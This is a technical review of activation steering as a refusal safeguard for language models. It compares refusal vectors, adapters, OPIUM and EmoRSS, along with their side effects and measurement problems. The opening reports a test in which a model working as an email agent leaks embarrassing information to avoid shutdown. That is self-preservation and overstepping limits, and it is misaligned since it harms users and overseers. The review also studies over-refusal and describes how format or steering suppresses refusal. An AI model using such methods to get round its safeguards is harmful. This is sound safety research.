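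Refusal steering also reduced leaks in a simulated office where the model worked as an email agent and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. The leak rate fell from 39% to 8%. The safety prompt had no clear effect, and the adapters nearly eliminated leaks. The adapter result calls for some caution because ReLU steers trained on the handbook alone also reduced leaks, by 19 to 28 points, while lowering correct tool use by 33 points. A model that is worse at using tools may leak less because it fails to send the email. This can't explain the result for refusal steering, which left tool use almost intact.

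Three other models, from the Llama, Gemma and Nemotron families, gave broadly similar but smaller and more variable results. Lowet and Kurzeja also tried more elaborate steering methods, citing AlphaSteer, and found no consistent improvement over the plain vector.

### Finding the strength

An adapter has a natural setting of α = 1, the strength at which it was trained, but a difference-in-means vector has no equivalent. At α = 1 the vector should make the model refuse even harmless requests, because the selection procedure picks vectors that do so. An operator who wants those requests answered therefore has to find a smaller α by testing.

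Lowet and Kurzeja call this test a calibration sweep. They measured misuse and over-refusal at α = 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, and chose 0.3 because it gave the best defence for an acceptable rise of about 10 points on XSTest. They used the same tests for the final results, which gives refusal steering a slight advantage in the comparison and makes the adapters' lead on multi-turn misuse more convincing. The LoRA adapter kept that lead at every strength they tried, at the same level of over-refusal. An operator would have to repeat the sweep for each model and vector, and the result would hold only for requests like those in the test.

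### Raising the strength only for flagged sessions

Lowet and Kurzeja propose that a monitor could watch whole sessions for persistent misuse and raise α only for the user or session concerned. The model could then keep answering harmless requests in that session, whereas many current safeguards end the conversation.

Suppose a monitor flagged 80% of the sessions with misuse and 2% of the harmless ones, and steering was applied only to flagged sessions. If steering added 10 points of over-refusal, the average increase over all harmless sessions would be only 0.2 points, and most sessions with misuse would still be steered. But users in the flagged harmless sessions would face the full 10-point increase, possibly for the rest of their conversation.

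The proposal suits adapters better than refusal vectors. A monitor takes time to detect a pattern, so the sessions it flags will often be long, and refusal steering at α = 0.3 prevented few harmful replies in long sessions. A higher α might prevent more, but it would also cause the model to refuse more harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test a system with a monitor, so its error rates and their effect on users are unknown.

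### A coarse control or a useful defence

Joad and colleagues conclude that such interventions are "not suitable as principled safety mechanisms", because they reduce many kinds of refusal to one coarse control. Lowet and Kurzeja treat adjustable strength as an advantage, at least for their adapters. The two views differ more in the steering strengths they emphasise than in their evidence. At α = 100, Gemma refuses nearly everything, and no operator would choose that setting. At a calibrated strength, refusal steering stopped about two thirds of the successful single-turn misuse on Qwen3.5-4B with little loss of ability.

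The objection still holds in part, because a fixed vector can't test whether a request is harmful and relies entirely on the distinction the model already makes. When that distinction fails, as it does in long manipulative conversations, moderate steering doesn't restore it. Refusal steering is a reasonable extra safeguard for an operator who can measure how often the model refuses harmless requests and complies with harmful ones, but it is a poor choice as the main safeguard.

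Whether steering prevents enough harm to justify its false refusals depends on the mix of requests. Suppose that 100,000 requests include 100 disguised attempts at misuse and 1,000 harmless requests that sound as alarming as those in XSTest, and that steering doesn't affect the rest. At the rates for Qwen3.5-4B, steering would prevent 24 harmful replies and cause about 100 false refusals, or roughly four for each harmful reply prevented. If the same 100 attempts came as multi-turn conversations, it would prevent about eight harmful replies, with about 13 false refusals for each. An operator might accept these ratios if the harmful replies could help someone build a weapon, but reject both if the replies would only be rude.

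## Effects on ability and on other safety behaviour

A steering vector changes activations that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can affect much more than refusal. In published tests, the effect on ability ranges from almost nothing to losing more than half of a model's maths score. Steering one safety behaviour often changes others, and steering for a harmless purpose can weaken refusal.

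### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer. To find a feature that controls refusal, they listed the features that were active on two or more tokens in the model's refusal of one harmful request. There were fewer than 100, and they amplified candidates from this list.

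They then clamped the best feature, which means holding its activation at a fixed value c. Because they add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, clamping amounts to this update:

x ← x + (c − a)d

Here a is the feature's current activation and d is its direction. So this is ordinary activation steering with a strength that varies from token to token. The table gives the results, in percentages. MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems:

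| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33 | 6.03 | 68.80 | 65.00 | 82.50 |
| Safety prompt | 69.50 | 18.10 | 68.00 | 67.20 | 83.50 |
| Clamped at 10 | 90.65 | 40.63 | 58.62 | 60.11 | 69.98 |
| Clamped at 12 | 96.02 | 68.36 | 35.98 | 53.82 | 35.56 |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased justified refusals by about 5 points but more than tripled the drop in MMLU accuracy, from 10 points to 33. At 12, the model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

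O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain these losses. The steered model chose option C on MMLU much more often than any other, which suggests that its answers depended less on the questions. Steering with features unrelated to safety can also reduce accuracy. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more, and in one reply the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a repeat of the refusal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 67.95% to 59.09% on MMLU and from 78.85% to 60.65% on GSM8K.

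### Ability losses in later studies

Later results vary widely. Lowet and Kurzeja's refusal vector had almost no effect on coding or tool use, while García-Ferrero and colleagues' best political vector lowered scores on an engineering exam by about nine points. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, mostly preserved benchmark scores at every angle of rotation, except on Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped at angles between 160° and 280°.

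Steering inputs that don't need it can damage a model's abilities unnecessarily. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that intervenes only when an activation falls on the wrong side of a decision boundary. With a compassion vector, the method largely preserved Llama-3.3-70B's abilities. With an honesty vector, it lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, because ordinary text fell on the wrong side of the boundary and the method kept correcting it.

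The broadest comparison so far is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models with up to 500 target concepts. A judge scored how clearly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The side-effect score averaged 11 measures of language quality, ability and safety. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more clearly than prompting without larger side effects. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

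The plain difference-in-means vector, the usual choice for refusal, did poorly. On the 2B model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 but lowered the score for relevance to the instruction by 0.27 (both scores run from 0 to 2). Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by only 0.11. When the prompts were in languages other than English, the vector still raised the concept score by 0.31, but it lowered relevance by 0.61, more than twice as much as before. An operator who calibrates a vector on English requests could therefore underestimate the damage in other languages.

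This ranking may not carry over to refusal. The concepts came from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, and all the single-layer methods acted at layer 20, which may suit some methods better than others.

### How often steering one behaviour moves another

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured spillover across nine areas of safety, using 18 datasets and three main models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered five of the areas: refusal, implicit bias, explicit bias, and two kinds of hallucination (contradicting the given text and inventing facts). The four areas they didn't steer were reasoning, honesty about facts, moral and political judgment, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

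Their measure of spillover, which they call entanglement, is the typical size of the change on the n datasets outside the steered area:

E = √[ (1/n) Σ_d (y′_d − y_d)² ]

Here y_d is the score on dataset d without steering and y′_d is the score with it. Because the differences are squared, improvements count as much as losses, and one large change can dominate E. If the scores on three datasets stayed the same and the score on a fourth moved by 20 points, E would be 10.

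Reasoning changed little, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgment changed most, by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on the other two models. Some individual changes were far larger, including a 76% deterioration in one social behaviour. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one setting and 28% to the left in another, so the direction of a side effect on one model does not reliably predict its direction on another.

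The study tested removing refusal but not increasing it. Removing it changed behaviour in nearly every other area, and most consistently increased sycophancy and attempts to prolong the conversation. The results therefore don't show how much increasing refusal would change the same behaviours.

Siu and colleagues also tested two safeguards that other refusal methods use. Dropping the limit on KL divergence often more than doubled entanglement. Replacing the limit with a CAST-style gate gave a better trade-off for refusal and hallucination, but not for bias. The bias questions were so similar to ordinary requests that the gate opened when it shouldn't have.

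Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often spillover occurs, which these figures don't show, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours on three models, and about 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers varied each vector's strength within a range that kept the text coherent, and a judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairings of a vector with another behaviour showed a statistically significant effect, so each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average.

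Most of these effects were modest, with a median significant change of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. A single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation. For instance, a vector for minimal answers also made the model give fewer examples. Safety-related behaviours fitted this pattern less well and differed more between model families.

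### Can similarity to the refusal direction predict the harm?

A safety check that needs little compute would be to calculate the cosine similarity between a new vector and the refusal direction before using the new vector. The evidence on whether this check works is conflicting.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy. Harmful compliance typically changed by less than 15 percentage points on plainly worded requests, but often rose by more than 30 on adversarially worded ones. It rose when the steering vector pointed away from the refusal direction and fell when the vector pointed towards it. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect in five of the models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen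 3B.

Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. In three versions of the test on Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal was 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24. Across all behaviours, similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, and cosine similarity is the same either way. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

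The two studies measured different things, which may account for much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues reported results for the adversarial format where the effect was clearest, and their published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues scored refusal on mostly ordinary prompts. For an operator, a vector that points strongly away from refusal is a warning sign, but a similarity near zero doesn't show that the vector is safe.

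Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast, which estimates how the layers after the injection point transform the vector and compares the result with a probe for the behaviour of interest. Among the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It needs no steered replies, but it is wrong too often to replace a direct test.

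### Harmless aims that weaken refusal

A developer can weaken refusal without intending to. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, used only harmless data to steer three models either to refuse fewer harmless requests or to write replies in JSON, a structured data format. Both vectors had the intended effect. For example, the share of valid JSON replies from Llama-2-7B rose from 61% to 74%.

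The vectors for fewer refusals and for JSON output both also increased harmful compliance in all three models, even on plainly worded requests, and adversarial wording increased it further. The vector for fewer refusals raised Llama-3-8B's harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%, with little benefit, since the model had refused only 2% of the harmless test requests to begin with. Some loss of safety was to be expected from this vector because it directly concerns refusal. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's harmful compliance from 0% to 11.5%, which is more telling because a file format has nothing to do with harm.

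Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering changes how the reply opens, and that the later tokens follow from that opening. In support, they found that the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models was largest over the first few tokens. A JSON reply normally opens with a bracket, which leaves less probability for "I" and the other refusal openings. This can lower the margin without changing whether the model detects harm.

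They also plotted activations in two dimensions, and about 60% of harmful requests moved to the harmless side of a dividing line. This is weaker evidence because the plotting method distorts distances.

### OPIUM: one vector, two objectives

In *OPIUM* (July 2026), Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues try to repair such vectors. Their method can make a refusal vector more selective, or stop a vector with another purpose from weakening refusal. In both cases, it replaces the original vector with a new one that must meet two objectives.

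For a refusal vector, the objectives are:

- On harmful requests, the model should end up in the same internal state as with the standard refusal vector.
- On harmless requests, it should end up in the same state as with no steering at all.

The method measures the state z at the last token of the prompt, a few layers after the injection point. It then adjusts v to minimise:

L(v) = ‖z_v(harmful) − z_refusal(harmful)‖² + λ‖z_v(harmless) − z_none(harmless)‖²

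The subscripts show which vector is active, and λ sets the weight of the second objective. Optimisation starts from the standard vector and rescales v to its original length after every step, so v can't satisfy the second objective by shrinking. The method needed 80 harmful and 80 harmless requests for this use.

The objectives conflict because the same v is added to every request. Suppose the later layers responded to a given vector in the same way for every prompt. If e is the change that v causes in z, and e_R is the change that the standard refusal vector causes, the loss becomes ‖e − e_R‖² + λ‖e‖². This is smallest when e = e_R / (1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, the value used here, the new vector would have two thirds of the standard vector's effect on every request, harmful or not. Fixing the length of v wouldn't prevent this, since v could turn partly towards directions that the later layers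 ignore. The new vector can therefore be more selective than the standard one only if the later layers respond differently to harmful and harmless requests.

The table gives the results in percentages. Attack success is the share of 320 harmful requests that the model answered. The other two columns are for 318 harmless requests that sound sensitive, which a judge sorted into full answers, partial answers and refusals:

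| Model | Vector | Attack success | Full compliance | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 32.50 | 56.29 | 95.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard refusal | 14.06 | 38.36 | 88.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OPIUM | 27.50 | 61.32 | 94.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.31 | 43.71 | 56.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard refusal | 15.31 | 38.99 | 51.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 20.31 | 41.01 | 54.09 |

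On Qwen, the standard vector cut attack success from 32.50% to 14.06%, but full compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 56.29% to 38.36%. Outright refusals rose by only about 7 points, so most of that fall came from full answers becoming partial ones. OPIUM raised full compliance to 61.32%, above the unsteered level, but it cut attack success only to 27.50%, about a quarter of the standard vector's reduction.

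On Llama, OPIUM kept half of the safety benefit and recovered 2 of the nearly 5 points of lost compliance, a gain of about six requests. A weaker dose of the standard vector might do about as well, which Aravindan and colleagues can't rule out because they used a single strength. If only outright refusals count, d′ on Qwen was 2.1 without steering, 2.3 with the standard vector and 2.2 with OPIUM, and on Llama it was 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. By this measure, OPIUM separated harmful from harmless requests no better than the standard vector. Its clearest advantage was in the number of full answers on Qwen.

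The second use reverses the roles, so the new vector has to match the original one on harmless prompts and the unsteered model on harmful prompts. A vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, raised Qwen's attack success from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM brought it down to between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on the layer at which it compared states. With OPIUM, Llama's attack success was 16.9% to 19.7% across the three layers tested, below the 25.6% without steering.

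These results look better than those for over-refusal, but the method is hard to tune. There is no principled way to choose the comparison layer, and on Qwen the choice determined whether the model ended up slightly safer or less safe than without steering. Raising λ from 10 to 25 slightly increased Qwen's attack success, from 33.1% to 34.7%, although a larger λ should protect refusal more. The optimisation must also be repeated for every new vector. The two objectives can conflict too. If a vector is meant to make the model write in another language, matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts may pull its refusals back into English.

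### Shared features as a cause

The most common explanation for side effects is that behaviours share features. A model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is known as superposition. If so, the features' directions must overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along one also adds 3 units along the other.

Several experiments support some form of sharing. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains. A general disturbance wouldn't depend on the vector's sign in this way. When Ong and colleagues steered along random directions, scores changed by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

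Removing the suspected overlap is a more direct test. When Li and colleagues took the refusal component out of their vectors, the effect on harmful compliance consistently shrank, so the overlap causes at least part of it. It isn't the whole cause, because in Aravindan and colleagues' comparison the same correction didn't fully restore safety on Qwen. In that comparison, the correction also weakened the intended effect on Llama.

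*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 features in each of four models. Measures such as how crowded a feature's direction is and how often the feature is active alongside others partly predicted how widely steering it would affect other features. The best predictor differed between models. The study measured effects on internal features and token scores, not on behaviours such as refusal.

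Experiments therefore support sharing in this broad sense, but superposition is still only a conjectured explanation for it. Siu and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and *Angular Steering* attributes Qwen2.5-3B's losses to interference between features without testing this.

### Activations outside their usual range

Steering may also produce activations that did not occur in training, which the later layers then process badly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a version of the first part of this explanation. For a random steering vector, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching the activation from any ordinary prompt. The paper extends this result to trained models.

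However, the theorem doesn't show whether a push will do damage, because it applies to pushes of any size, and tiny ones usually do none. The damage presumably depends on how far the activation ends up from the usual range, and in which direction. Ong and colleagues' random vectors also produce unfamiliar activations but barely changed behaviour, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation.

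The link between distance and lost ability is untested in this work. Xu and colleagues assume it in their formula, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists it among several hypotheses. The link is consistent with the sudden losses in Phi-3 Mini between clamp values of 10 and 12, but so are other explanations in which damage grows faster than steering strength.

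### Effects that build up over many tokens

Most methods steer at every token. The model stores information about each token in an attention cache and uses it when computing later tokens, so steering one token can affect all the tokens after it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that small changes therefore compound into oversteering, and proposes changing the cache just once, after the model has processed the prompt.

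A comparison in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) fits this account. When the best versions of an existing method steered every token, the model answered MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses. Steering only the last token of the prompt avoided this. But steering every token also means much more steering in total, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of build-up. An MMLU answer is also a single letter, so any build-up of errors would have to happen across the prompt rather than the reply.

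*VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models at the paragraph breaks in their answers, directly tested whether the edited cache entries affect later tokens. It ran 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without steering, and the edited entries had very little effect on later tokens. Only 3–5% of tokens were steered, though, so effects could still build up when a method steers all of them. Xiong and colleagues steered throughout the reply, and the difference between their steered and unsteered models was largest at the start and then levelled off, whereas steady build-up would have made it grow.

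Both tests compared the models on fixed text, so they did not measure the drift that can build up as a model writes its own reply. Steering may change one word, the model continues from that word, and the reply drifts further with each sentence. It is not yet known whether this drift causes much of the lost ability.

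## Where the margin and the behaviour part

An intervention can move the margin without changing what the model does. Two interventions can also move it by the same amount but affect the replies very differently. EmoRSS is a useful test case because Miao and colleagues measured both the margin and the replies.

### How distress changes refusal

Miao and colleagues asked whether a user's distress makes models refuse harmless requests. They prefaced 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests with a calm statement ("My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced.") in one version and a distressed statement ("My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed.") in the other, leaving the requests unchanged. They used half of the requests to develop their method and the other half to test it.

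In one example, a calm user and a distressed user both asked Llama-3.1-8B for advice on writing a fictional story that resembles a deception. The model gave the calm user a list of steps, but refused to help the distressed user and suggested a mental health professional.

On the test requests, distress raised the two-set margin for the first token by an average of 0.73 on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.23 on Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal, averaged over three datasets, rose from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama and from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen. Out of 128 requests, the number over-refused rose from 8 to 27 on Qwen and from 22 to 25 on Llama, an increase of only three requests.

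This difference between the models was hard to predict from the activations. Distress moved harmless requests along the refusal direction by similar amounts, 0.16 standard deviations on Llama and 0.21 on Qwen.

### The steering method and its results

EmoRSS tries to subtract the part of this shift that concerns refusal:

1. A probe finds the layer that best separates refused from answered requests (layer 22 in Llama and 25 in Qwen) and supplies a refusal direction.
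2. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations at that layer into 16,384 features. The method keeps the 32 whose directions align most closely with the refusal direction.
3. For each of these features, the method calculates δ_j, the average change in activation from the calm to the distressed version of a request.
4. It turns these changes back into a vector and subtracts it at the last position before the reply:

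v = s Σ_j δ_j φ_j

h ← h − ρv

Here φ_j is the direction of feature j, s is a scaling constant and ρ is the steering strength. At ρ = 1, the method subtracts the estimated shift once. This reduced the rise in the margin from 0.73 to 0.61 on Llama and from 3.23 to 2.09 on Qwen. Over-refusal fell by one request on Llama and from 22.92% to 18.75% on Qwen.

For their main results, Miao and colleagues therefore used much larger strengths, ρ = 20 on Llama and ρ = 10 on Qwen. The table compares these results with other methods on the distressed requests:

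| Method | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.35% | 0.00% | 22.92% | 0.52% |
| EmoRSS | 7.29% | 0.00% | 7.29% | 2.08% |
| AdaCD | 8.33% | 4.69% | 10.94% | 1.04% |
| Surgical | 13.54% | 1.04% | 15.10% | 3.12% |
| SelfCD | 4.69% | 31.77% | 2.60% | 18.23% |

EmoRSS had the best balance of the two errors on both models. Harmful compliance on Qwen rose from one request to four. MMLU accuracy rose from 58.4% to 60.3% on Llama but fell from 65.0% to 61.5% on Qwen.

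At these strengths, the method cut Llama's over-refusal of calm requests from 18.23% to 4.17%, so on Llama it reduces over-refusal in general, not just the part caused by distress. On Qwen, over-refusal of calm requests barely changed.

### Similar margins, different behaviour

Miao and colleagues also steered the calm requests towards refusal in several ways, including along a random direction and along a direction built from 32 random features. The next table puts these controls beside the effect of distress:

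| Change | Llama: margin | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: margin | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.23% | 0 | 5.73% |
| Distressed opening | +0.73 | 21.35% | +3.23 | 22.92% |
| Random direction | +0.30 | 19.79% | +0.26 | 5.21% |
| Refusal direction | +0.63 | 22.92% | +0.41 | 5.73% |
| Random features | +0.13 | 22.40% | +0.39 | 5.21% |
| Refusal features | +0.85 | 32.81% | +1.10 | 12.50% |

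On Llama, the random direction moved the margin by 0.30, nearly half as much as the refusal direction. Reversing it moved the margin by −0.29, so the shift wasn't caused by general disruption. The random direction probably overlaps by chance with something that affects the opening words. A shift of a few tenths is therefore weak evidence that a vector is related to refusal.

On Qwen, the refusal direction raised the margin by 0.41 but left over-refusal unchanged at 5.73%. This alone doesn't show that the margin is misleading. If a model refuses when the margin passes some threshold, a small shift changes only the replies to requests just below that threshold, and there may have been no such requests.

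A threshold can't so easily explain the results on Llama. The distressed opening and the refusal features raised the margin by similar amounts, 0.73 and 0.85, but over-refusal rose by 3 points with the distressed opening and 15 with the refusal features. The random features barely moved the margin, yet they increased over-refusal more than the distressed opening did. With 128 requests, some of these differences may be due to chance, but the gap between 3 and 15 points is hard to explain that way.

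### The first word is ambiguous

The simplest reason the margin and the behaviour can differ is that a refusal and an answer can start with the same word. Miao and colleagues tested a gate that switched EmoRSS on only when the margin was positive. On Llama, the gate switched it on for 108 of the 128 distressed harmless requests, although the model had refused only 25. Replies to an upset user often begin with sympathy, and "I'm sorry you're going through this" starts with the same word as "I'm sorry, but I can't", which may explain many of the false alarms.

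On Qwen, the gate opened for 17 requests, although the model had refused 27, so at least ten refusals had a margin of zero or below. EmoRSS lowered Qwen's over-refusal only to 18.23% with the gate, compared with 7.29% when it steered every request.

The first word predicts refusal better on technical questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) collected open-ended replies to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies, and about 87% of its replies that began with "I" were refusals. Qwen3-8B refused far less often, and only about 60% of its replies that began with "I" or "As" were refusals. The study identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", which guarantees some of the agreement between first word and refusal.

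### Replies that change course

A reply can also begin by complying and then refuse, or the reverse. Models seldom switch like this without steering. Among 8,512 refusals by seven models, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found 31 that began by complying, with the refusal typically starting about 22 tokens in. In 29 of them, the model declined before giving any of the requested content.

Interventions on the opening words can make such reversals much more common, as with the SafeDecoding replies that refused and then agreed to help. SafeDecoding changes only how the first two tokens are chosen, and the original model, which generates the rest, may still prefer to answer. The rule against taking steering vectors from the last layers guards against a similar problem.

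### Declining without the usual words

Many refusals contain no stock phrase. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* detects refusals by matching their openings against a learned list, and it missed 715 of the 8,512 refusals. Of the missed refusals, 37% opened by deflecting the request and 26% by objecting to it. Another 25% refused explicitly, but in wording the list didn't cover, such as "No, I cannot".

The wording of a refusal also depends on how the software picks tokens. Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely. On Qwen2.5-7B, raising it from 1 to 2 cut the share of refusals that began with a stock opening from 75.8% to 51.1%. A token set chosen at a low temperature may therefore miss many refusals at a high one.

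Distress in a prompt sometimes led the models to offer sympathy instead of an answer, and steering hardly reduced these replies, which leave the user no better off than a refusal. In a further test, Miao and colleagues included the distress within the request instead of placing it in front. Of 124 replies to harmless requests, 34 from Llama and 36 from Qwen acknowledged the user's feelings and ignored the question. EmoRSS reduced these only to 33 and 31, although it cut explicit refusals from 7 to 2 on Llama and from 2 to 1 on Qwen.

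The opposite error, an apology followed by a full answer, affects the main results for EmoRSS. The over-refusal rates come from a phrase rule that counts any reply with a refusal-like opening as a refusal. For Qwen, the rule counted 27 refusals of distressed requests, but a judge found that only 18 of the same set of replies failed to answer the question, so at least nine of the 27 were answers. With EmoRSS, Qwen's refusals fell by 17 under the phrase rule, but its unanswered requests fell by only nine, from 18 to 9, under the judge's count. The two counts nearly agree on Llama, with falls of 15 and 14.

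### Formats that leave no room to refuse

A model told to answer a multiple-choice question with one letter has no natural way to refuse. Epifantsev and colleagues compared this format with open-ended versions of the same questions, which came from a benchmark of 3,668 items on hazardous knowledge. Llama often refused the open-ended versions but almost never the multiple-choice ones. It also chose the correct letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on questions it never refused.

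The instruction to give only a letter, rather than the list of options, caused the drop in the probability of the refusal token. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, adding the instruction reduced this probability from about 0.5 to about 0.05, or from 0 to −2.9 in log-odds. When the prompt said that the question was multiple-choice but didn't ask for only a letter, the probability stayed between 0.34 and 0.52.

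The format also changed the activations. At layer 11, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended versions and under 0.04 for the multiple-choice ones, close to the 0.03 of ordinary harmless prompts. Disabling ten attention heads that promote the answer letters raised the refusal token's probability from under 0.01 to about 0.05, so competition from the letters explains only part of the effect. On Qwen, the difference in activations was weak, and disabling heads didn't restore refusal.

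A margin between two answer letters can mislead in the same way when researchers use it to test a steering vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published vectors on two models. The refusal vector greatly increased the preference for the refusing option in A/B questions, but in open-ended replies the change in refusal was −0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. Similarly, in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering towards refusal did not raise the average refusal score for open-ended replies, which was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with it. Steering away from refusal lowered the score to 2.25.

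Not every refusal vector fails in these ways. The vectors that Cheng and colleagues chose with the refusal metric reliably produced refusals in full replies, perhaps because the metric came from the same chat format the models replied in.

### Decisions made in written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so their first token begins the reasoning rather than the answer. A first token like "Okay" counts as neither compliance nor refusal. Researchers can measure the margin after the reasoning instead, but the result then depends on what the model happened to write.

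*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in experiments that included removing safety refusals. It found that the model's decision depends on both its written reasoning and its activations, so steering the activations while leaving the original reasoning in place often fails to change the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for prompts the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the first sentence of the reasoning largely determined the outcome.

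For models that reason before answering, a single margin can't summarise the preference for refusing a request. A better estimate would average the margin over several samples of reasoning, but this removes much of its advantage in speed.

### What keyword detectors miss

Judging whole replies solves these problems only if the judge is reliable, and many steering experiments use a list of refusal phrases as the judge. *Look Before You Steer* checked its detector against an independent judge on 160 replies, half of them refusals. The detector had a precision of 97.9%, so nearly every reply it flagged was a refusal, but its recall was only 57.5%, because it missed 34 of the 80 refusals.

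The detector agreed with the judge less often as steering grew stronger. Agreement was 78.1% overall, 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at 20. Since half the replies at each strength were refusals, a detector that never flagged anything would also score 50%.

Other checks showed the same pattern of high precision and low recall. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a phrase list missed 41 of 94 refusals by 32 models, mostly indirectly worded ones, while a model trained to judge refusals had a recall of 92.6%. Yang, Meier and colleagues found that phrase matching caught only 36% of the reasoning model's refusals.

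Keyword detectors do better where refusals follow a template. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using them to measure over-refusal on XSTest, citing earlier work in which their results were close to human judgments. The paper also notes that base models, which have had no chat training, don't reliably follow these templates when they refuse. Detectors can also mistake a real answer for a refusal when a refusal phrase appears in the middle of it. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a hand check confirmed 63 of 67 flagged replies, and the other four were all errors of this kind.

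Low recall distorts steering results even when it is constant. If steering raises the true refusal rate from 40% to 60%, a detector with 57.5% recall would measure a rise from 23% to about 35%. *Look Before You Steer* defines the strength a feature needs as the smallest strength that raises the measured refusal rate by 10 points. At this recall, the true rate would have to rise by about 17 points. The paper therefore argues that its strengths are probably too high and that the relationships it reports are probably stronger than measured.

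That reasoning is safest if recall is the same for every vector and strength, but recall probably varies. If it fell to 30% under strong steering, the refusal rate measured by the same detector would drop from 23% to 18% even though the true rate rose by 20 points. Recall could also differ between vectors, because Joad and colleagues found that steering directions differ mainly in how the model refuses. A vector that produces "I cannot" would then look more effective than one that produces requests for clarification, even if both prevented the same number of answers.

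### Optimising the margin

All these errors become more serious when researchers select or train a vector on the margin. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes when this happens, treating the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If extreme values are more common in the discrepancy than in the goal, the top candidates score well mostly because of the discrepancy. Selecting harder then stops improving the true result or makes it worse. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

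Choosing the steering vector that raises the margin most could select one that doesn't make refusal more likely. Suppose 159 candidates raise the margin by up to 3 by making refusal more likely, and one raises it by 8 by making every reply start with "I". A search for the largest margin would select the last one. A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain such a vector.

Refusal rates can mislead in the same way. On Llama, Miao and colleagues tested a version of EmoRSS that subtracted the whole average effect of distress, without restricting it to the 32 features. Over-refusal fell to 1.56%, lower than with the full method, and harmful compliance stayed at zero, the same as with the full method. But the model's MMLU accuracy was 24.1%, about what guessing would give. Some of its replies were probably too damaged to contain either a refusal or useful help.

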